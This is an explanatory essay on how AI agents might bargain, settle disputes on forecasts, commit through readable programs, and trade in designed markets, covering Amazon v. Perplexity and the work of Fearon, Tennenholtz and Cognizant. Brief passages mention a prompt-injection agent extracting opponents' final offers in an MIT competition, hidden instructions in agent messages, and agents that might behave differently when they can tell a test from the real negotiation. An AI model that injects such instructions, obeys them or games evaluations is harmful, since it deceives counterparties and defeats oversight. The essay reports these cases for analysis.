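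Users can only switch away from an agent that bargains badly if they notice, and a shopper whose agent pays $12 too much for headphones sees only a completed purchase. Switching may also be harder than Krier assumes. His ideal agent learns its user's habits and values over a long time, and a new one would have to start again unless the user could transfer the record of what the old one had learned. Krier does want users to control that record, and Shahidi and colleagues go further by calling for regulators to require that agents work across platforms. They warn that if successful providers need to build their own AI models, the market for agents could become as concentrated as the market for models.

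### Amazon, Perplexity and the right to bring an agent

Agents can bargain only on platforms that admit them. Shahidi and colleagues report that platforms object to outside agents using data and services without sharing the cost of providing them, while agent companies suspect platforms of suppressing competition. Fradkin, one of the five co-authors, works for Amazon, though the group states that the views are its own.

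The main American case began in November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the agent did not identify itself and broke the site's terms of service. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Precedent seemed to favour Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in 2016 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Facebook could bar Power Ventures from its systems even though users had willingly shared their login details with the company.

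Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports that a district court granted Amazon a temporary ban on Perplexity's Comet agent on 9 March 2026, but that the ban was soon put on hold after an order from the Ninth Circuit. The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the ruling depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and exchanges data with Amazon from there. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the page. Because those servers never contact Amazon's directly, the court held that the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. An agent that visited Amazon from its maker's servers might fare worse in court.

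The ruling does not establish a general right to bring an agent. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the court confined it to the computer-access laws and the facts before it. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Commenting on McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users themselves.

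On 10 September, an appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). By 1 December, a judge had cut parts of that complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about the agent on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). The case is still open.

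A platform can also block an agent without going to court. Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. Constantin reports that Amazon said Muse should respect its decision not to take part, just as a food delivery app should respect a restaurant's. Amazon also objected that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods.

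Coase's argument applies to this quarrel too. Amazon, Meta and Perplexity are few and have plenty of lawyers, so the cost of negotiating can hardly explain why they have not agreed on a price for access. They may be waiting for the courts to decide who holds the right, and therefore who should pay whom. There may also be no price that would suit both sides. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports Perplexity's claim that Amazon wants to block Comet because agents do not look at advertising. If Amazon earns more from those advertisements than an agent company would pay for entry, bargaining between the two would end in exclusion. Shoppers would lose out too, without having taken part in the bargain.

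### Predictions that researchers could check

If the case for free bargaining is right, agents should raise the share of worthwhile deals that people complete. The gain should be largest for small deals and deals with many parties, which the time and expense of negotiating most often prevent. To test this, researchers would need to know both sides' reservation prices, as they do in experiments that assign those prices. Counting completed deals would not be enough, because agents can also close bad ones.

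Prices for the same good should also move closer together, because agents can compare every seller. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the internet to have this effect and were largely wrong, perhaps because people's time became more valuable as searching became easier. Agents don't have that shortage of time, but they may reveal more to sellers about what each customer will pay, and sellers may then charge each customer a different price. Price differences between shops could then shrink while those between customers of the same shop grow, so a study would have to measure the two separately.

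Coase's theorem also implies that as bargaining takes less time and money, who starts with the right should matter less to the outcome. Suppose one town gives bars the right to play late and a similar town gives neighbours the right to quiet. Once residents and bars have agents, late concerts should become about equally common in both. If they remain much more common in one town, something other than the time and money needed to negotiate is blocking deals, such as holdouts or the endowment effect.

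## The case for settling contests on a forecast of who would win

Holdouts and the endowment effect can keep a bar and its neighbours from making a deal. Rivals who are ready to fight for a prize face another difficulty, because both may expect to win. Supporters of forecast-based settlement want the rivals' agents to agree on each side's chance of winning and divide the prize in that proportion instead of fighting.

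The argument comes largely from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) pointed out that most explanations of war show only why a leader might think it worth the losses, not why two sides that both expect losses fail to avoid them by agreeing beforehand to roughly the outcome the war would produce. Economists had already asked the same question about lawsuits that go to trial instead of settling.

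### A deal that beats fighting

Suppose companies A and B both claim a contract worth $100,000. A legal fight would cost each of them $20,000, and A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning. A can expect $60,000 − $20,000 = $40,000 from fighting, and B can expect $40,000 − $20,000 = $20,000. Any settlement that gives A between $40,000 and $80,000 of the contract's value therefore leaves both companies better off than fighting. In general, A's expected winnings are its chance of winning multiplied by the contract's value, and the bargaining range for A's share runs from those winnings minus A's costs to those winnings plus B's costs. The width of the range equals the total cost of the fight.

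The range exists whenever fighting costs something, as long as the companies can split the prize and neither enjoys gambling. A company that could not survive losing everything would accept even less than 40 to avoid the risk, which widens the range.

A forecast-based settlement gives A 60 and B 40. Each gets what it could expect to win and keeps the 20 it would have spent. But other divisions would also leave both companies better off than fighting, and a company may prefer one of those. If the fight would cost A only 10 and B 30, any division that gives A between 50 and 90 would do so. A could then argue that it deserves 70, the middle of that range, because a fight would cost B more. So the agents have to agree to follow the forecast as well as agree on what it is.

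### When both sides expect to win

Now suppose A puts its own chance at 80 per cent and B puts its own at 70 per cent. A wants at least 80 − 20 = 60 and B wants at least 70 − 20 = 50, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. In general, there is no deal when the two estimates add up to more than 100 per cent plus the total cost of the fight as a percentage of the prize. Here the estimates add up to 150 per cent, and the limit is 140 per cent because the fight costs 40.

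A forecast that both companies trust restores the range of settlements they would both accept. If they agree that A's chance of winning is 60 per cent, any share for A between 40 and 80 is acceptable to both. They do not have to trust the forecast completely. If each moves only halfway from its own estimate to the forecast, A puts its chance at 70 per cent and B puts its own at 55 per cent. A then wants at least 50 and B at least 35, so both would accept 60 for A and 40 for B, in line with the forecast.

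Fearon gives the war between Russia and Japan in 1904 as an example. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about the recent improvements in its own army. Russia made no real concessions in the negotiations before the war, largely because its leaders did not believe Japan would dare to attack.

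People with the same facts can also disagree because a contest is too complicated for them to analyse well. Agents could reduce this kind of disagreement by reading every document in a case or running the same simulation on the same data. They can do less about disagreement that arises because one side is hiding facts.

### Cheaper fights leave less room

If agents reduce the cost of fighting to 5 for each company, A can expect 55 from a fight and B can expect 35. The bargaining range shrinks from 40–80 to 55–65, so a disagreement that was harmless before can now prevent a deal.

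| Cost to each company | A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | Least A accepts | Least B accepts | Shares for A that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 40% | 40 | 20 | 40 to 80 |
| 20 | 70% | 50% | 50 | 30 | 50 to 70 |
| 5 | 60% | 40% | 55 | 35 | 55 to 65 |
| 5 | 70% | 50% | 65 | 45 | None |

Agents could therefore cause more fights while making each one less destructive. But if the companies spend what they save on more legal work, as rivals do in a Tullock contest, each fight costs as much as before and the range of settlements both would accept stays as wide.

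Settling also saves less when a contest is cheap to fight. If the savings fall from 40 to 10, a forecast that costs 12 is no longer worth producing. Forecast-based settlement is therefore most useful for contests that remain expensive after people start using agents, such as a long trial or a price war.

### Bluffing and confidential inspection

Companies could in principle show each other their evidence and arrive at the same estimate. Fearon argues that rivals often don't because each also wants a good deal, and so has a reason to exaggerate its strength. If B could announce how hard it would fight, it would always choose the announcement that made A demand least, so A would learn nothing from it. In July 1914, for example, the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where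 the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Rivals can make a threat believable by taking expensive steps, such as mobilizing troops or hiring a costly law firm, but these steps can cause the fight they are meant to prevent. A rival that honestly discloses its plans can lose its advantage. If Japan had explained how it planned to win, Russia could have prepared for the attack.

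A computer program that acts as arbiter and then deletes what it has read could solve part of this problem. Each company would give it internal memos, budgets and witness statements. The program would return the chance that A wins and delete everything else. Both companies could inspect the code beforehand to confirm that only the forecast leaves the machine, whereas nobody can check a human expert's promise to forget a secret.

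The forecast can still reveal private information. If A expected to win nine times in ten and the arbiter puts its chance at 50 per cent, A learns that B has something important that A didn't know about, and may try to find out what it is. Both companies would therefore have to agree to accept the result before seeing it. The arbiter also has to know that the documents are genuine and complete. A company with a weak case would prefer to avoid the inspection, though its rival could infer a good deal from a refusal.

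Principals would be unwise to trust their negotiating agents with the same secrets. The prompt-injection agent in the MIT competition got opponents to disclose even their final offers, according to MIT Sloan. A principal can prevent its negotiating agent from leaking its best evidence by not giving the agent that evidence.

### Prizes that rivals cannot split

Some prizes, such as a brand name or a seat on a board, cannot be divided. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because one side can usually take the prize and pay the other, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. Rivals can also use a lottery, as Mafia bosses reportedly did to allocate construction contracts among families.

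Parties can settle a contest with a lottery whose odds match the forecast. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties that would otherwise go to war over a territory. They avoid the destruction by instead holding a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

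However, the draw settles the contest only if the loser accepts the result. If B loses a 60–40 lottery over the contract, it has nothing but could still expect 20 from a legal fight, so it will fight unless something prevents it.

Fixed terms can rule out a settlement even between players who agree on the odds. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a war game between pairs of language models, the kind of AI model that underlies most agents. The models accepted only one of 14 peace proposals and three of 46 ceasefires. A win earned three points and peace earned each side one, so a model that put its chance of winning above one in three could expect more points from fighting on. Unless deadlock or mutual destruction is likely, at least one side's chance will be that high. The weaker model could not offer the stronger one two points and keep half a point for itself, so the refusals are weak evidence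 of how agents would respond to a division based on a forecast.

### Why rivals break their promises

Rivals that agree on the odds, stakes and costs of a fight may still fight because they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. Suppose A and B compete for a region that yields 100 a year for two years. A price war would cost each of them 20, and the winner would keep the region for both years. A's chance of winning is 30 per cent now but will be 90 per cent next year, when it gets a much better agent.

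B can expect 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 from a price war this year. If B waits, the most A can offer is all of this year's 100, because next year B will be too weak to resist and A will take everything. So B starts the price war now. Both would prefer a deal that gave B 140 and A 60 over the two years, since A can expect only 40 from the price war. But the deal requires A to give B 40 next year, when A will have no reason to. Fearon explains many preventive wars in this way, with a party that expects to become weaker attacking now because it fears the peace it would later have to accept.

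An advantage for whoever strikes first can also prevent a settlement. Suppose A wins 85 per cent of the time if it moves first and 35 per cent if B does. By attacking first, A can expect 65 and B can expect 45. These add up to 110, so no split of 100 gives both enough to hold back. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare among states and that the advantage usually only narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept. Agents that can sign a supplier to an exclusive deal or file thousands of claims within minutes might make the extreme cases more common.

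Repeated dealings discourage cheating only while the parties expect to deal again. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports on 320 simulated games in which language models could go to war. Communication made war less common. When the game had a known length of exactly ten periods, every game ended in war, as the theory predicts when players cannot punish a betrayal in the last round.

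In the two-year region example, A could solve the problem by placing 40 in escrow today. Agents might also make promises that the other side can verify by reading their code.

### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagined players who submit computer programs to act for them, each of which can read the others before it decides. In the heirs' prisoner's dilemma, in which each spends either $10,000 or $30,000 on the lawsuit, both could submit this program:

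```
if the other program is identical to this one:
    spend $10,000
else:
    spend $30,000
```

Two copies recognize each other and hold back, so each heir can expect $40,000. If B submits any other program, A's program spends $30,000 and B can expect at most $20,000. Neither heir gains by switching programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The heirs cooperate in a single meeting, without deposits or future rounds. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the economist McAfee described the same program in 1984.

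Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against opponents trying to hurt it. For the heirs, that is $20,000 each. Many unequal outcomes qualify, including one that averages $42,500 for A and $27,500 for B. The theorem does not determine which outcome the heirs will choose, and they may submit programs that require different ones.

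The short program is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that one irrelevant change, such as an added comment, stops two such programs from recognizing each other. Agents from different companies would never match.

One repair is to judge a program by its behavior. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise simulates the opponent and does whatever the opponent would do against it. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until eventually one of the simulations cooperates by chance. The programs above it copy that choice, and both end up cooperating. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this approach has the advantage of treating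 two programs the same if they act the same.

Another repair, which goes back to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), uses mathematical proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, analyse a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate if they are allowed to search long enough, even though each first needs proof about the other. If a short enough proof of mutual cooperation existed, both would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, implies that a statement with this property does have a proof. The program cannot be exploited as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

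Commercial AI agents are much harder to read. A company may let a rival question its agent but not inspect its model, and nobody can yet prove how a large neural network will act. Duclaux and colleagues show that if a player can replace a cooperative program with one that defects, and the opponent cannot tell them apart, reading programs does not change the possible outcomes. In their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation. Testing an agent beforehand helps only if the agent cannot distinguish the test from the real negotiation.

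Companies may therefore do better to put the promise in a small, readable program outside the agent, such as one that holds a deposit. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) instead studies commitments that others can check after the fact. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that ordinary contracts already bind each party on condition that the other is bound too. A less welcome example from the same paper is that sellers who promise to match competitors' prices can keep prices as high as a monopolist would.

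### Improving on a fight without predicting it

Sometimes the companies cannot agree on a forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for agreements that do not need one. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off as before, whatever the agents would otherwise have done.

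Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, work through an example based on Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The players could be two companies that use the same brand name and must each insist on it or back down. If both insist, they go to court and lose 9 each. If only one insists, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both back down, they get 3 each. Company B could also leave the market, which would give A 8 and B nothing. B would never do so unprompted, because backing down always gives it more. But the companies can earn at most 6 between them if both stay, so they could share the extra 2 that A would earn if B left.

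Under the agreement, the agents write "insist" or "back down" on slips of paper that have no effect on their own. A binding contract then determines the result of each combination.

| What the agents write | Without the agreement (A, B) | With the agreement (A, B) | How the contract produces the new result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both insist | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A draw: 5 chances in 12 of going to court, otherwise both back down |
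| Only A insists | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | B leaves and A pays it 3 |
| Only B insists | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | B leaves and A pays it 5 |
| Both back down | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | B leaves and A pays it 4 |

Neither company does worse in any row, so both can sign even if each is convinced that the other would have backed down. The contract is designed to keep some risk of going to court. If it ruled out a lawsuit, the agents would have less reason to back down, and a company that had expected to get 5 might end up with less. Under the contract, every figure is half the old one plus 2.5, so insisting is exactly as tempting as before, compared with backing down.

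The guarantee therefore holds only if the agents treat the new game like the old one. That is plausible for agents that care only about the payoffs, but the slips and payments might lead a language model to behave differently. The companies also need a contract that both can enforce and a common way to measure gains and losses. In games that Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated at random, such improvements were considerably more frequent and larger when players could pay each other.

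### The race to commit first

The ability to make binding promises can also cause fights. In the dispute over the contract worth 100, A would accept anything above 40 and B anything above 20. If A's agent irrevocably demands 75 before B's agent has acted, B does best to take the remaining 25. B's agent could instead commit first to demanding 55, leaving A with 45. If both agents commit before learning of the other's demand, their demands total 130 and they must fight.

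Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents that care only about consequences may want to commit as early as possible, before they have thought enough, and that the results could be disastrous. DiGiovanni adds in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that an agent might avoid learning what its rival has promised, to show that the rival cannot gain by moving first. The rival may do the same. His model does not assume that the agents will end up with compatible demands.

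A fallback clause can limit the damage from a clash, though it does not stop agents from making stubborn demands. DiGiovanni and his co-authors imagine two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. Each prefers a different slot, which is worth 3 to its own principal and 1 to the other, and a third slot is worth 1 to each. If both assistants insist on their favorite, there is no meeting and nobody gains anything. But each could add a clause saying that if their choices clash and the other has the same clause, they will meet in the third slot. DiGiovanni and his co-authors prove that players would want some clause of this kind, provided they are certain that nobody will punish them for having it.

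Another proposal is a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that both sides can see a clash and withdraw, but agents might then race to be the last to decide. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay about artificial superintelligence, has a potentially fatal flaw in its argument, its author reported in April 2025. The author now claims only that the essay's solution might keep a small overlap between demands from ending in disaster.

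### Performing for the forecaster

A settlement based on a forecast gives both sides a reason to influence the forecast. In the example, each extra percentage point in A's forecast chance of winning is worth 1 to A, just as it would be in a real fight. If A would have spent 20 on lawyers to win over a judge, it may spend 20 on consultants to win over the arbiter. The settlement saves money only if impressing the arbiter costs less than fighting. States that settled their disputes this way would still have a reason to buy weapons, even if they never used them.

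The arbiter can weaken that incentive by considering only evidence that existed before the dispute began, or by limiting how much each side may submit. It can also round its forecast. When fighting costs each company 20, A will accept a share up to 20 below its expected winnings, so the arbiter could round to the nearest 10 points without driving either company back to court. Most small improvements in a company's case would then leave its share unchanged, although a company just below the point where the forecast rounds up would have more reason to spend. When fighting costs only 5, rounding can shift a company's share by as much as it saves by settling.

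Settling contests on forecasts could also attract claims that nobody would have fought for. A claimant with a 5 per cent chance of winning $100,000 would not spend $20,000 on a lawsuit, but a simple rule that paid claimants their expected winnings would give them $5,000. Agents could file such claims by the thousand, like the applications on Freelancer.com. The rule could pay nothing to claimants whose chances are too low to justify a lawsuit, but more weak claims will qualify as lawsuits become cheaper.

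### Contests without precedent

An arbiter can learn from thousands of similar lawsuits, but it has few comparable cases to learn from when two companies fight over a new kind of product. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) followed language models' forecasts during the conflict between Iran and the United States. The models first predicted that diplomacy would resolve the conflict, and later predicted a stalemate in which economic losses would wear both sides down. A settlement based on the early forecasts could have been very different from one based on the later ones.

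Supporters can reply that an inaccurate forecast can still be useful. If A's true chance of winning is 60 per cent and the arbiter says 45, A gets 45, which is 15 less than a perfect forecast would give it but more than the 40 it could expect from fighting. Both companies still gain by not fighting. In this example they can tolerate an error of up to 20 points, but only 5 points if agents have made fighting cheap.

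This reply works less well when one company can spot the error. If B knows that the arbiter overlooks a weakness in B's product, B will agree to a forecast exactly when the error favors B. The companies could prevent this by accepting the arbiter for all their future disputes, before they know which ones will arise. Unbiased errors would then tend to cancel out over the years, but that would do little to help a company whose survival depends on a single dispute.

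### Settlements that mirror power

A settlement based on a forecast favors the side more likely to win, whether or not that side should win. When only one heir had an agent in the earlier example, that heir won the lawsuit 91 per cent of the time. A forecast-based settlement would give that heir $91,000 of the painting's value, mostly for having better software. Similarly, in Fearon's model, a side with a stronger army gets a larger share of the territory.

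Supporters answer that the weaker side would do worse by fighting. If B has a 30 per cent chance of winning the contract dispute, it can expect 10 from a fight and gets 30 from a settlement. But the weakest parties may never be offered a settlement. With a 10 per cent chance, B would expect to lose money by fighting, so it gives up. A then takes everything and has no reason to give B the 10 it would get under a settlement based on the forecast.

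The arbiter could instead forecast how the court would rule if both sides were equally well represented. If the two heirs' claims are equally good, each would then get $50,000. But the heir with the only agent would refuse, because they can expect $82,600 from the lawsuit. Only a court or a law could make them accept the fairer forecast.

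## The case for confining agents to markets and rules built for them

Supporters of designed markets want binding rules in place before agents deal with one another, and would let them trade only where a fixed procedure decides who gets what. A stronger agent can deceive a weaker one when they haggle freely, and private settlements follow whatever power each side already has. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that developers cannot make agents safe one model at a time, because safety will depend on the world the agents share. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly came to a similar concern after asking what regulators needed to know about AI products, and he now studies the mechanisms that an economy of agents still lacks (*Tim O'Reilly on market design in the age of A.I*, 2026).

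### What trading rules can do

Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which computer programs traded by making random offers. Programs whose only restriction was that they could not trade at a loss realised almost as much of the possible surplus as human traders did, while programs without that restriction did not. Aldridge concludes that a market's rules matter more than its traders' skill. But random traders do not bluff or collude, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how well rules work against clever agents.

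Rules can also stop a race like the one among London's share traders. Budish and his co-authors proposed that exchanges collect orders over a short interval and clear them together at a single price, so that traders would compete on price instead of speed. The same idea might have helped when agents flooded the job queue in Anthropic's experiment. If the system had drawn lots among the waiting jobs once a minute, and could tell which requests came from the same agent, agents would have gained nothing by repeating their requests.

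A drawback of such auctions is that no new price can form between them. Taiwan's stock exchange replaced frequent auctions with continuous trading in 2020. A study that Aldridge cites found that shares in small and medium-sized companies then became easier to trade and their prices more accurate. But faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

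### A separate economy for agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) offer the broadest plan for designed markets in *Virtual Agent Economies*. Like Krier, they work at Google DeepMind. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. They call such an economy intentional if someone designed it, and emergent if it grew up as people adopted agents. It is permeable if money and problems pass easily between it and the human economy, and impermeable if they don't.

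| | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergent** | Agents shop and trade wherever people do | Agents trade mostly with one another because dealing with people is impractical |
| **Intentional** | A supervised agent market that trades for real money | A sealed test market with play money |

Tomašev and colleagues expect that, unless someone intervenes, an agent economy will emerge without deliberate design and will be permeable, meaning open to the human economy. They compare the danger to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading sent American share prices plunging before they largely recovered within about half an hour. According to Aldridge, high-frequency traders amplified that crash but did not start it. If agents caused a similar crash in a permeable economy, people outside it would lose money too.

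One possible barrier is a separate currency for agents, with supervised exchange into ordinary money. The barrier could only be partial, since a fully sealed economy would be useless to people. No single company or government controls how permeable the economy is, because that also depends on what everyone else does.

A separate currency could also give people equal bargaining power. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of an auction in which everyone starts with the same amount of money and bids for shared resources. Agents might bid for computing power, access to data or a high-priority slot. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if no user would rather have another user's purchases and leftover money than their own. Suppose two users have 100 credits each and one user's agent wins a holiday apartment for 70. The result passes if the winner prefers the apartment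 and 30 credits to 100 credits, and the other user prefers the 100 credits.

Tomašev and colleagues concede that even with equal budgets, a more capable agent may bid more effectively. People without agents would also need another way to have their preferences counted.

To stop one person from collecting credits through many accounts, Tomašev and colleagues suggest a proof of personhood, a credential showing that each account belongs to a different person. Agents would also carry signed records of past deals. For example, a marketplace might certify that a seller's agent had delivered 500 orders, and a buyer's agent could check the signature and decide whether to trust that marketplace.

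Automated overseers would watch trading and flag suspicious activity. Another automated system could freeze the payment and collect the records, and human experts would review only the hardest or most serious cases. Little direct evidence supports these proposals yet. Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised pilots, such as one in which agents manage a university campus's energy grid.

### A price computed by code

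Agents already have shared protocols for tools, payment and identity, but Aldridge points out that none of them determines who gets a scarce good. An arbiter could do part of that job. *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes one that Cognizant, a technology services company, built as a demonstration. This arbiter does not judge who is right, as an AI arbitrator of legal disputes would. The paper is a vendor's account of its own system, and it explains the procedure but offers no evidence of how well the arbiter would work in a real market.

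In Cognizant's example, a consumer wants a Christmas trip to Santa Cruz for at most $1,000. The buyer's side records the request and the price limit in a mandate that cannot be altered. The consumer's agents can ask travel companies about prices, but the answers are not binding. To trade, an agent asks the arbiter to open a negotiation, and a program on the seller's side submits a sealed bid. The language models do not choose the numbers. The arbiter returns either a binding offer or a notice that there is no agreement. The consumer must approve an offer before the system holds the money, confirms that the trip is available and issues a receipt.

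Suppose a package has a catalogue price of $1,050 and the seller's floor is $910. The arbiter takes the lower of the buyer's ceiling and the catalogue price, which is $1,000, and sets the price halfway between that figure and the floor:

($1,000 + $910) / 2 = $955

If the ceiling were $900, there would be no deal. The catalogue price protects eager buyers. Someone with a ceiling of $1,500 would pay $980 instead of the $1,205 halfway between $1,500 and $910.

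The equal-weight Nash bargaining solution is $955, the price p that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, (1,000 − p) × (p − 910). At $955 each side gains $45 and the product is 2,025. At $970 the buyer gains $30 and the seller $60, and the product falls to 1,800.

Nash proved in 1950 that only this solution meets four conditions. It leaves no joint gain unused and treats parties in identical positions alike. The result also stays the same if a party measures its gains in different units, or if someone removes an option that the solution did not select. A designer can drop the equal treatment by giving one side more weight. If the seller had twice the buyer's weight, the price would be $970.

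Hidden instructions in an opposing agent's messages cannot change this price, because it is set outside the conversation. Cognizant also bars agents from filling in the mandate themselves, because language models are often too kind and trusting.

However, the price reveals each side's secret limit to the other. A buyer with a ceiling of $1,000 who receives an offer of $955 can work out that the seller's floor is 2 × $955 − $1,000 = $910, and the seller can work out the buyer's ceiling the same way. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) describes a hotel demonstration that restricts repeated negotiations over identical bookings to stop agents from finding the floor by trial and error. But a buyer could learn the floor from one offer, decline it and request a slightly different stay with a ceiling just above that floor.

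### Why each side misstates its limit

Cognizant acknowledges that its arbiter does not guarantee honest bids. The table shows what happens if the buyer understates the $1,000 ceiling as $920, or the seller overstates the $910 floor as $990. It measures gains from the true limits.

| | Seller reports $910 | Seller reports $990 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer reports $1,000** | Price $955; each gains $45 | Price $995; buyer gains $5, seller $85 |
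| **Buyer reports $920** | Price $915; buyer gains $85, seller $5 | No deal |

Each side does best by bluffing against an honest opponent, but if both bluff, they lose a deal worth $90. This has the same structure as the game of Chicken.

In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), Chatterjee and Samuelson worked out how far each side should bluff when a buyer and a seller submit sealed offers without knowing each other's limits. In the split-the-difference version, the buyer and seller trade at a price halfway between their offers if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's.

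Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the best-known equilibrium, the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4. Neither can do better by changing strategy while the other keeps the same one. The buyer's offer reaches the seller's asking price only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4.

For example, a buyer who values an item at $700 offers $550, and a seller whose cost is $300 asks for $450, so they trade at $500. A buyer who values the item at $475 offers only $400, which is below the same seller's asking price, so they don't trade, even though a sale would have created $175 of surplus.

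If both sides were honest, the average surplus would be 1/6. With bluffing it is 9/64, or about 84 per cent of that. Only 56 per cent of worthwhile deals go through, but the ones that fail would have created the least surplus.

### What no procedure can achieve

In the same year, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Their theorem applies when buyer and seller each know only their own limit, the limits are independent, and the ranges of possible limits overlap. No procedure can then meet all four of these conditions:

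- A trade takes place whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller.
- Honest reporting is each side's best choice if the other side is honest.
- Neither side, knowing its own limit, expects to lose by taking part.
- The procedure needs no outside money.

The second condition does not exempt agents that bluff. An honest procedure could take each side's true limit and apply the bluff that side would have made, so it could achieve anything that agents achieve by bluffing. Aldridge lists giving up truthfulness as a way to keep the other properties, but the split-the-difference auction gives up truthfulness and still loses worthwhile deals. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, no voluntary procedure that needs no subsidy can achieve more than 84 per cent of the possible gains from trade. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* (2022) mentions that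 one motivation for the theorem was to contradict Coase's.

In the Santa Cruz trip, the arbiter could remove any reason to bluff by charging the buyer the seller's floor of $910 and paying the seller the buyer's ceiling of $1,000. Each side's report would then affect whether they trade, but not its own price. But someone would have to cover the $90 difference, which is the entire surplus from the deal.

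The two sides could fund this subsidy through a membership fee. If limits are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, the subsidy averages about $167 per meeting, so each member would pay about $83. Someone who does not yet know what they will want to buy would benefit from joining at that price. A buyer who knows that an item is worth only $300 to them expects to gain $45, less than the fee, and would rather stay out. Agents could therefore trade more efficiently if their principals joined for a year in advance and could not skip meetings that looked unprofitable.

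Repeated dealing can help even without that commitment. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* gives the conditions under which two parties can make every worthwhile trade even though either may leave in any period. They can do so because a party that leaves loses the gains from future trades. The paper also considers an intermediary who collects money from the parties or pays them in each period.

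A larger market reduces the loss too. Suppose three buyers would pay up to $1,000, $960 and $930 for similar rooms, and three hotels would accept $880, $910 and $925. All three pairs could trade. McAfee's 1992 procedure, which Aldridge describes, would leave out the last pair and use its limits as the prices, so the remaining buyers would pay $930 each and the remaining hotels would receive $925 each. None of them could improve their price by bluffing. The market would lose a trade worth $5 out of a total surplus of $175, and the operator would keep $10. Supporters of designed markets can therefore argue for bringing agents together instead of leaving each pair to haggle alone. But this does little for a unique item such as the heirs' painting.

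For one buyer and one seller, *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2021) proves that the best feasible procedure secures at least a tenth of the gains that honest traders would make, whatever the distribution of their values. This worst-case guarantee is well below the 84 per cent in the example.

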